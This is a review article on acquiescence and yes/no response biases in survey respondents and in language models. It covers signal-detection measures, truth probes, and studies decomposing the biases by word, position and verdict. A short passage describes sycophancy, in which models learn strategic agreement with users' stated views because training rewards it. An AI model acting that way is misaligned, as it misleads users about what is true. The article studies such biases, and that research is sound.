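# Acquiescence bias in language models' truth judgments and internal representations

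## Yes-saying in surveys and true/false answers from language models

Acquiescence bias, or yea-saying, is a tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of what the question says. This tendency and its opposite, nay-saying, are response styles, meaning consistent ways of answering that do not depend on an item's content. Survey researchers have studied acquiescence bias in people for more than fifty years. More recently, researchers have begun to look for it in language models, partly because people usually find out what a model holds true by asking it about one statement at a time. A model that answers "true" too readily will seem to hold views that it has merely agreed to.

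A survey can detect acquiescence bias by randomly assigning respondents to opposite wordings of the same claim. Suppose half judge the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half judge "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Someone who knows the story was invented answers "false" to the first or "true" to the second, and counts as a disbeliever either way. Someone who answers "true" to everything counts as a believer under the first wording and a disbeliever under the second. Because assignment is random, the share of believers should be the same in both halves without acquiescence, so any surplus under the affirmative wording measures the bias.

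### How large the effect is in people

The usual estimate of acquiescence bias in surveys is about 10%, which goes back to *Survey Research*, a review of survey methods by Krosnick (1999). *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites that estimate and uses Krosnick's definition of the bias as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content".

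The pope item comes from a December 2020 survey. For *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the survey in August 2025 with some newer political claims added. They recruited 2,193 people from the online marketplace that had supplied the original respondents and 3,036 from an online panel with better quality control. Endorsement of a claim was 11.7 percentage points higher under the affirmative wording in the marketplace sample and 4.9 points higher in the better-controlled panel, compared with 14.7 points in the 2020 data. If the bias toward answering "true" is equally strong under both wordings, it raises the share of believers under the affirmative wording and lowers it under the other by the same amount, so each gap is twice the bias. In the better-controlled panel, the bias is then about two and a half points.

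So the size of the bias depends a good deal on who is answering. This variation can mislead researchers about how traits are related, as well as about the headline percentages. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which the bias could badly distort the relationship between two traits, and in some cases reverse its sign. If agreeing raises the score on two questionnaires, yes-sayers score high on both, and the two traits seem related whether or not they are.

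Reversing a statement with "not" can itself cause errors, because people handle negation badly. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) describes a 1961 experiment on statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". People made errors on 35% of the statements containing "not" and on 2% of the affirmative ones. A difference between answers to a statement and to its negation can therefore reflect some misreading as well as acquiescence.

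### Why people say yes

One standard explanation for yes-saying is deference. An agree/disagree item can suggest that the researcher believes the statement, and a respondent who feels lower in status than the researcher may go along with it. A related explanation is that some people are polite by disposition and agree to avoid friction. The other standard explanation is low effort. Saris and colleagues say that people who test a claim first look for reasons it might be right, and that a respondent in a hurry stops there and agrees. In their review, they count more than a hundred studies that found the bias and report some support for each explanation.

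Recent evidence favours low effort as the explanation for yes-saying, at least in online surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take polls. Before any screening, 7% of them answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. That share fell to 1% after Mercer removed everyone who had claimed at least one of four near-impossible things, such as using a made-up social network called Fizzypress or visiting the International Space Station (10% said they had been). Low effort may not be the whole explanation, since some of these respondents probably say "yes" to qualify for more paid surveys.

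The difference between the two panels of Cruz and colleagues also suggests that low effort contributes to acquiescence, as does a puzzle that prompted their work. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2025) had corrected a coding error affecting 14 respondents in the 2020 data. The correction left the main findings standing but made acquiescence look strongest among the most educated, contrary to decades of earlier results. Cruz and colleagues found no link with education on their better panel, and they attributed the original pattern to inattentive respondents and respondents who falsely claimed degrees. Low effort does not explain all acquiescence, however, since a gap of about 5 points remained on the better panel even among respondents who passed every attention check.

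Neither explanation applies directly to a language model, which is not paid for finishing early and has no social rank to be conscious of. But a model learns from human writing, which is Braun's reason for expecting a similar tendency, and it usually goes through further training in which developers reward some kinds of reply over others. Either stage could make a model more likely to agree or more likely to disagree, so the human studies give a reason to test for a bias and a method for doing so, but little basis for predicting the result.

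### Three ways to read a truth judgment

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of processing steps called layers, and after each layer the model represents the token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The model uses the activations from the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model from Google with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token at each layer.

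A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and answer questions helpfully. A tendency to answer "yes" or "true" could arise at either stage of training.

The most direct way to get a model's judgment is to ask for a written answer. Braun gave models legal texts with questions such as "Is this clause valid?" and told them to answer with one word. Of about 152,800 replies to yes/no prompts, 99.4% consisted of only "yes" or "no". Written answers are what users see, but they don't show how much probability the model gave each word. A model can write "yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 51% or 99%.

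Reading the probabilities directly avoids that loss. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common version, in which the prompt gives six worked examples, then a statement with the options A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". The score is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B, so probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B give a score of 0.75. The same calculation works with the words "true" and "false". The score still depends on the answer tokens, however, so a model biased toward the letter A would score every statement too high.

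A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, here truth, from a model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains and tests one roughly as follows. The researchers give the model statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the final token's activations at one layer. They fit a logistic regression on 70% of the statements and test it on the remaining 30%. The regression assigns a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define a direction in activation space, called a truth direction, and a statement's score is its position along it. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of false statements from the average activations of true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe, including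 this simpler one, and finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher than true ones. AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "true" and "false", so adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

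Probes are attractive because they need no answer word. According to the review of earlier work in *Not One Belief* (2026), a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, so a probe might recover a judgment that the written reply misstates. The same review warns that a probe can learn its task from the training examples instead of revealing what the model represents. This warning is especially relevant to yes-saying. In one set-up in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a model judges the same proposed answer under three instructions: say Yes or No to whether it is correct, choose A or B, or say Yes or No to whether it is *incorrect*. If only the first instruction is used, "this answer is correct" and "the next word is Yes" nearly always coincide, so a probe could be tracking either.

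### Sensitivity and criterion

Whichever readout a researcher uses, two quite different things determine how often a model calls statements true: how well it tells true from false, and how much evidence it needs before it answers "true". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates them. It needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model calls "true", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it calls "true". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who apply the theory to language models, give the standard formulas:

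d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. The sensitivity d' measures how well the answers separate true statements from false ones. The criterion c is the amount of evidence needed for a "true" answer, measured from the neutral point, so it is negative when answers lean toward "true" and positive when they lean toward "false".

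The formulas follow from assuming that each statement produces some amount of evidence for its truth, and that these amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one centred at −d'/2 for false statements and one at +d'/2 for true statements. The model answers "true" whenever the evidence exceeds c, so z(H) equals d'/2 − c and z(FA) equals −d'/2 − c. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

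Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false statements, and calls 90 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones "true". Its d' is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53, and its c is −½(1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51, which is a clear lean toward "true". Its accuracy is 75%, since it gets 90 true and 60 false statements right, but accuracy alone doesn't show the lean. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

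| Model | H | FA | d' | c | Accuracy if 50% of statements are true | Accuracy if 80% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward "true" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 75% | 84% |
| No lean | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.54 | 0 | 78% | 78% |
| Leans toward "false" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 75% | 66% |
| Always answers "true" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −2.58 | 50% | 80% |

The first and third models have the same accuracy on the even mix and opposite habits. On a test where four statements in five are true, the model that never discriminates at all beats the one with no lean. (A rate of exactly 1 has no finite z, so the last row uses a usual correction, which replaces it with 1 − 1/(2N) for N statements.)

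Real models can also have nearly the same accuracy despite opposite biases. Dong and colleagues tested gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a benchmark about when to call an external tool. Averaged over the cases that needed a tool and the cases that did not, accuracy was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. The models were deciding whether to act, not judging facts, so these results don't show how either would treat a factual statement.

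Factors other than acquiescence can also affect the value of c. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 Americans judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. The participants called 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones "true", and their average c was +0.38, a lean toward "false". This does not necessarily contradict survey findings of yes-saying, because people may hold back from answering "true" for other reasons, such as a headline looking unlikely. Dong and colleagues make the related point that a criterion calculated from true/false labels depends on the mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. To isolate acquiescence, a researcher has to vary the wording while holding the content fixed, as the two versions of the pope item do.

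The first question about language models is whether they lean toward "yes" or "true" when they judge statements. The second is whether the truth directions that probes find in their activations encode this lean as well as the truth of the statement. If they do, a third question is whether the methods psychologists developed for human questionnaires can separate the two.

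## Preference for a word, a position or a verdict

A model that answers "yes" gives an affirmative verdict, writes a particular word, and usually picks the option printed first, since most prompts end with something like "answer yes or no". A surplus of "yes" answers could come from a preference for the verdict, the word or the position, and a surplus of "no" answers is ambiguous in the same way. Only a preference for the affirmative verdict would mean that the model accepts claims too readily. The most thorough attempt to separate the three preferences grew out of a puzzle about moral advice.

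### A lean toward "no" in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and language models the same dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. In one of their studies, with 474 human participants, they reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Unlike the human participants, most of the models leaned toward "no" under both wordings, so their advice flipped with the phrasing.

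404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the pattern with someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model's answer to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" is "no". Its answer is also "no" when the question is whether to stay in the meeting rather than help, which contradicts the first answer. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models.

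The bias probably comes from post-training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the final study compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the bias. The comparison is clean but covers only one model family.

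This could reflect nay-saying, a preference for the word "no", or omission bias, a preference for inaction. The two are easy to confuse because answering "no" to a moral question often means recommending that someone do nothing. Cheung and colleagues also found that models favour inaction more strongly than people do.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) shows how the confusion arises. The benchmark presents each of 218 scenarios in two frames. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. The first frame asks "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. The rate of this bias ranged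 from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

However, doing nothing means answering "no" in both frames, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction. Rewording the second question, for example as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish the two, because doing nothing would then mean answering "yes".

### How sycophancy and truth bias differ from yes-saying

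In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with what the user thinks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as strategic agreement, which models learn when training rewards siding with a user's stated preferences. Sycophancy therefore requires a user's view to agree with, and agreeing may mean answering "no". If a user writes that theft is never justified and then asks whether a particular theft was acceptable, the sycophantic answer is "no", while the acquiescent answer is "yes".

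Sycophancy could still produce acquiescence. A model might treat a bare statement as the user's opinion and go along with it, just as some survey respondents defer to the researcher. Removing explicit opinions from the prompt would not completely rule this out.

Truth bias is a tendency to believe that statements are honest whether or not they are true, and researchers measure it as a high rate of judging statements true. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* calls it default credulity. A high rate could come from trusting the speaker, from a preference for the word "true", or from acquiescence. Reversing the question to "Is this statement a lie?" helps here too, because a credulous judge answers "no" and an acquiescent one answers "yes".

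### Crossing the question with the printed order

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to find out what the lean toward "no" consists of. Nineteen of the dilemmas came verbatim from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Most of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations, and the study ran 1.35 million trials. Each trial was a new conversation with no user opinion in the question.

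The basic comparison changes one word. After reading the story, the model gets either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" followed by the action, and then the instruction "Answer ONLY with yes or no." Let p₊ be the probability that it sides with the action when the question says "approve", which means answering "yes". Let p₋ be the probability that it sides with the action when the question says "oppose", which means answering "no". Two numbers then describe the pair:

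z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance z runs from −1, always against the action, to +1, always for it. The contrast b is zero for a model whose two answers mirror each other, +1 for a model that always answers "yes", and −1 for one that always answers "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 80% of the time. Its z is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1, or +0.10, a slight lean in favour of the action. Its b is 0.30 − 0.80, or −0.50, which equals its overall rate of "yes" across the two questions (25%) minus its rate of "no" (75%). Someone who asked only the "approve" question would conclude that the model was fairly firmly against the action.

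In the usual audit, a researcher asks only a question and its opposite. Huang also repeats both questions with "no" printed before "yes". A preference for the word "no" affects b equally in both orders. A preference for the last option lowers b when "no" is last and raises it when "yes" is last. Averaging b over the two orders removes the effect of position, and half the difference between them measures it. If the invented model had a b of −0.50 with "yes" first and −0.10 with "no" first, the average would be −0.30 and the position part −0.20. These add up to −0.50, the contrast in the usual order.

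Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest contrast. Its b was −0.91 in the usual order, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time over the two opposite questions. A pull toward the last option accounted for −0.21 of this, and the remaining −0.70 did not depend on the order. Printing "no" first would therefore have reduced the contrast to about −0.48.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

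The −0.70 could still come from the word or from the verdict, because in a yes/no question they are the same token. Huang separates them by giving the verdicts arbitrary labels. The instruction is either "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no" or the same sentence with the letters' meanings swapped. Combining the two verbs, the two letter assignments and the two printed orders gives eight prompts for each dilemma.

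Across the eight prompts, each letter stands for "yes" half the time and comes first half the time. A model that favours the letter A, or the first option, therefore chooses "yes" and "no" equally often. So does a model that favours the action, because the prompts also alternate between "approve" and "oppose". If the model still picks the letter for "yes" more often than the letter for "no", the excess is verdict attachment. The same answers also give the strength of the letter and position preferences. All three are on the scale of b, where 0 is an even split.

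The table gives Huang's results for seven of the configurations. The second column shows the contrast an ordinary audit would find, and the third and fourth columns split that contrast. The last column comes from the separate test with letters.

| Model and reasoning setting | Contrast with "yes" printed first | Word and verdict together | Position | Verdict alone, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
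| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5, low | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no" nearly disappears when letters stand for the verdicts. Its −0.91 therefore reflects almost entirely a preference for word and position, not a disposition to reject things. With letters, the model shows a new surface preference of about 0.40 for one of the two, whichever verdict that letter stands for.

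GPT-5.6-Luna is the reverse case. An audit with a question and its opposite gives −0.08, with an interval that includes zero, so the model would appear consistent. But when it answered with letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" about 71% of the time, even though half the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. Huang found the same preference when repeating the eight-way crossing with the numerals 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, the Chinese words for yes and no, and "I do" against "I do not", each at three reasoning settings. All fifteen estimates, including those for letters, were between +0.16 and +0.42.

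The ordinary audit cannot distinguish preferences for a word, a position and a verdict because it combines their effects in a single number. Preferences that push in opposite directions can cancel out. Balancing the order in which the options are printed removes only the effect of position. Rewording the question cannot separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming as long as "yes" is the only way to give an affirmative answer.

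Simple cancellation may not fully explain Luna's result, though. With a verdict attachment of +0.42, Luna would need a word pull of about −0.45 (toward "no") to produce the −0.03 in the table. Yet when the labels were the Chinese words, the verdict attachment was still +0.36 and the pull toward the word for "yes" was +0.02, with no sign of an offsetting pull toward "no". Perhaps the English words behave differently, or perhaps having to translate a verdict into a code is part of what makes Luna say yes.

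Word preferences vary between languages. In an additional test on two small open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B strongly preferred German "nein" (−0.67) but had almost no preference between English "yes" and "no". NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano leaned toward "no" in English and "oui" in French. A general tendency to accept or reject claims should not change direction between languages, so these preferences seem tied to particular tokens.

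Reasoning before answering usually weakens these preferences. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.23 at high effort. But GPT-5.4 mini's contrast initially grew, from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, so reasoning does not reliably correct them.

### What the later version changed

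The title of the paper's first version, from July 2026, attributed the bias to order and wording, which was a fair description of the results. That version covered seven configurations of commercial models. With letters as labels, the verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero in six of them and −0.02 in the seventh. Huang concluded that no disposition to reject remained once word and verdict were separated. The only sizeable verdict attachments were in the two small open-weight models, including +0.26 for Nemotron with the letters A and B.

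The later version added five commercial models. Three of them, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Luna, account for all the large positive values in the last column of the table. The earlier result held for the models in the first version but did not generalise. Any claim here about "language models" in general, even one based on the larger set, will probably also fail to generalise.

### Measuring the stance without yes or no

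A model with such inconsistent answers might have no stance to distort. Huang checks this by asking about the same dilemmas in two formats that require neither "yes" nor "no".

One is a graded scale, on which the model rates how morally acceptable an action is from 0 to 10. The model then repeats the rating on a scale to 100, with the ends of the scale reversed, with "right" or "should" in place of "acceptable", and for the alternative course of action. Averaging over 24 such variants gives a stance, written θ, between −1 and +1. Changing the variant typically moved the rating by 0.10 to 0.21, which is small compared with the contrast of −0.91 that the yes/no format produced in Sonnet 4.5. At the median configuration, random variation between repeats of the same variant made up only about 10% of the spread, so a researcher who repeats a single variant a hundred times will badly underestimate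 the uncertainty.

In the free-text format, the model describes in its own words what it would do, and a second model records which course it chose. Huang checked these records by using judges from two model families. Both judges found that the model committed to a course in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite choices for those replies. The recorded choices also correlated well with the graded ratings, with a median of 0.87 across configurations. For example, Gemini 3 Flash rated one action +0.99 where the other models averaged about −0.67. Its free-text answers also chose the sacrificial course, so the unusual rating did not come from misreading the scale.

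With an independent estimate of θ, it is possible to ask when a pull will show. Huang models a pair of answers as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The pull is m, positive toward "yes", and s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance moves from against to for. Take a pull of −0.2 and an s of 0.2. For a dilemma on which the model is evenly split, with θ = 0, p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b is −0.46. For one where θ = 0.8, they are 0.95 and 0.99, and b is only −0.04.

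The same pull therefore has a large effect on close calls and an almost invisible one where the model strongly favors one answer. If factual judgments work the same way, a model could show no visible lean on easy questions about capital cities but a strong one on factual questions where its answer is uncertain. This is an extrapolation from the formula, since Huang tested no factual statements.

### How firm the results are

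Huang gives good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's negative contrast reflects a pull toward the word "no" rather than neutrality. Neutrality is a possible explanation because "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" are not perfect opposites, so someone with no view on a dilemma can honestly answer "no" to both. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning were both close to evenly split on nearly every dilemma, yet the fitted pull toward "no" was −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.03 for GPT-5.4 mini. Sonnet 4.5's lean also disappeared when letters replaced the words, whereas a lean caused by neutrality would have remained.

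Luna's result is more fragile. Huang reran all the binary questions on three configurations, this time reversing each question by replacing all of it instead of one verb. Following the style of Cheung and colleagues, one version asks about taking an action and the other about taking the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval around the new value included zero. It fell from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. The ordinary yes/no format went from almost no lean (−0.03) to a lean toward "no" (−0.29).

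Luna may have been ambivalent. An ambivalent person can both approve and oppose something but cannot take two incompatible courses of action, so the surplus of "yes" should shrink when the questions are about actions. But ambivalence would not explain why the surplus was missing with the words "yes" and "no". Either way, +0.42 describes how Luna handled one pair of verbs in one answer format. Sonnet 4.5's profile changed less. Its contrast went from −0.91 to −0.96 under the new questions and still came mostly from a preference for the word.

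The statistics rest on only 18 dilemmas, because models often refused to answer the two about veterinary care. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of dilemmas from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. This method is rough with so few dilemmas. In Huang's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90% of the time on average and 63% in the worst case. The main figures are several times larger than their margins of error, so they are safe from this problem, but many of the smaller entries are not.

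The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is also limited because many of its replies did not fit the required format, and only 43% of the planned sets of matching yes/no prompts were complete. Its result with letters comes from only 11 dilemmas. The direction of the bias is hardly in doubt, but the comparison between word and verdict is less exact than it appears in the table.

Some evidence suggests that the pulls extend beyond the original stories. Huang used the fitted values for Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers on ten new dilemmas before looking at those answers. The predicted average for the word part was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49; for position, they were −0.37 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so the averages were close partly because errors cancelled. The new items were also all moral dilemmas, so they don't test whether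 the pulls extend to other kinds of question.

The use of moral dilemmas matters more for factual judgment than the sample size does. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so there are no hits or false alarms from which to calculate the sensitivity d' and criterion c. Huang can show that two answers contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. The method carries over easily to factual judgment, though the sizes of the pulls may not carry over at all. A researcher could ask whether statements of known truth are true or false, and swap the letters assigned to the two verdicts.

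### Which component counts as acquiescence

Krosnick's definition of acquiescence refers to endorsing an assertion, which is a verdict. A model that writes "yes" because it favours the word is not showing a tendency to endorse assertions, since it would stop favouring the affirmative answer if that answer were labelled "B". The same is true of a model that favours whichever option comes first. Both are response styles, but acquiescence in the strict sense is positive verdict attachment, a surplus of affirmative answers that remains when word, label and position are balanced. Negative verdict attachment, a surplus of negative answers under the same conditions, is nay-saying.

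By that standard, the well-known lean toward "no" in moral dilemmas is mostly not nay-saying in the configurations where Huang found it strongest. The lean toward "no" that Braun found on yes/no questions needs the same check before it counts as a tendency to reject. The survey test with two versions of the pope item also can't distinguish a respondent who favors the word "true" from one who accepts claims.

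A tendency to accept statements regardless of content should also persist when the researcher words them differently. Luna's preference for one verdict persisted across five sets of labels but mostly disappeared when the questions changed, so it is a candidate for acquiescence that has met only one of the two conditions.

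## Whether models lean toward yes or true

Studies of language models have reported a lean toward "yes", a lean toward "no", and no consistent lean. The studies tested different models, but they also differed in their questions, permitted answers and baselines for measuring a lean, and these differences matter at least as much.

### Early reports

In an early report from 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatically correct and described a "yes-response bias", because the models accepted too many ungrammatical sentences. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) similarly reports that models, especially Bard and ChatGPT-3.5, were right more often about grammatical sentences than about ungrammatical ones.

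*Language Models Align with Human Judgments on Key Grammatical Constructions* (2024), a published reply by Hu and colleagues, compared the probabilities that models assigned to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found high accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a model can separate the two kinds of sentence well and still answer "yes" on very little evidence.

Nine language models tested on survey questions showed no clear lean toward yes. For *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote 176 survey items so that a choice between two views became a leading question. One original item asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version begins "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offers "A. Yes" and "B. No". The models, all from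 the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, answered each version 50 times. The study measured the change in the number of A answers between versions, so a fixed preference for the letter A should largely cancel out.

People tend to agree more when a question is leading. The models did not reliably do so, and they also changed their answers in response to typos, which people mostly ignore. The base Llama 2 models reacted more strongly to leading wording than the chat versions did, which suggests that post-training reduced this sensitivity.

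### Braun's legal questions

Braun thought the leading phrase might have made these results hard to interpret, since "yes" to "wouldn't you agree?" can mean either agreement or disagreement. The new experiment used 7,595 questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence defines a term or whether a clause caps a party's liability. Of the nine tasks, seven were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Five models answered: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

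Each question came in five phrasings. The neutral one named two options, for example "Valid" and "Void". The others asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?" If models acquiesce, they should answer "yes" to the second or third phrasing more often than they choose the first option in the neutral one.

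In English the opposite happened. Compared with the neutral version, the plain yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option, here "no", by 31% in Llama 3.3 70B, 203% in Mistral, and amounts in between in the other three models. "Do you agree" had a similar effect, and "Don't you agree" a somewhat weaker one. "Do you disagree" reverses the meaning of the answers, so "no" accepts the first option. Yet for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, "no" was more frequent than the second option had been in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

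German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The plain yes/no question changed the number of second-option answers by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. Each of these languages had only one task, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the task. Braun also notes that the study used only legal texts and one wording per condition. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

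### What the neutral question hides

These percentages depend on the neutral question being neutral, and for some models it was far from neutral. The table gives the shares for the English questions, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
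| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

In one small task, the neutral and yes/no versions both asked whether a clause stops a party from soliciting the other side's customers, and only the answer words differed. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, although half of them contained no such restriction. When it had to answer "yes" or "no", it said "yes" to 45 and classified 94% of all the clauses correctly. By Braun's measure this is a large shift toward "no", but most of the shift came from clauses that the model had wrongly called "Restricted" and now got right.

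The legal questions have right answers, so the sensitivity d' and criterion c can be calculated without the neutral version. On the liability clauses, Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" to 66% of those with a cap and 7% of those without one, for a d' of 1.92 and a c of +0.54, a lean toward "no". On the definitions, it said "yes" to 98% of real definitions and 86% of other sentences, for a d' of 0.91 and a c of −1.54, a very strong lean toward "yes". Both tasks used the same model and the plain yes/no format, so neither the model nor the answer words can explain the reversal.

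The result for "Do you disagree" has a different problem. A consistent model should say "yes" half the time across the "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" questions combined. Four of the five models said "yes" between 60% and 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. On the scale that Huang uses for moral dilemmas, those four have contrasts between +0.20 and +0.30, which is a lean toward "yes". Braun found a surplus of "no" because Braun compared the "no" answers with second-option answers, which express the opposite verdict.

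Even this reversal is uncertain, because Braun's figures for "Do you disagree" are inconsistent. The appendix lists 1,451 "no" answers from Llama 3.1 8B on the two largest English tasks alone, but a total of only 1,390 for all seven. The experiment does show that wording strongly affects these models' answers, but not that they favour "no" in English.

### Word frequency as an explanation

People may say "yes" by default because they hear it more often than "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* that language models can be used to test this idea, because the models learn from the statistics of text and have no social reason to agree.

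Bhatt and Ivanova turned two collections of simple statements into yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the right answer. The first collection covers general knowledge, for example "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" In the second, each question follows a sentence of context. For example, after a statement that Chao is making Yan's job easier, the question is whether Chao is helping Yan. Sixteen open-weight models from four families answered about 2,100 questions from each collection. Bhatt and Ivanova read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and defined bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers.

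Models from the same family usually leaned the same way on a given collection with a given prompt, but the direction changed with the collection and the prompt. With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed MPT's lean on the general-knowledge questions and Falcon's on the questions with context.

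A preference that arises only because one word is more common should not change direction like this. Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to remove such a preference by measuring the log-probabilities each model gave "yes" and "no" without a question, then subtracting these from the scores on the real questions. With worked examples, the correction removed only about 56% of the average bias on the first collection and produced an opposite bias of roughly the original size on the second. Without examples, it overcorrected on both.

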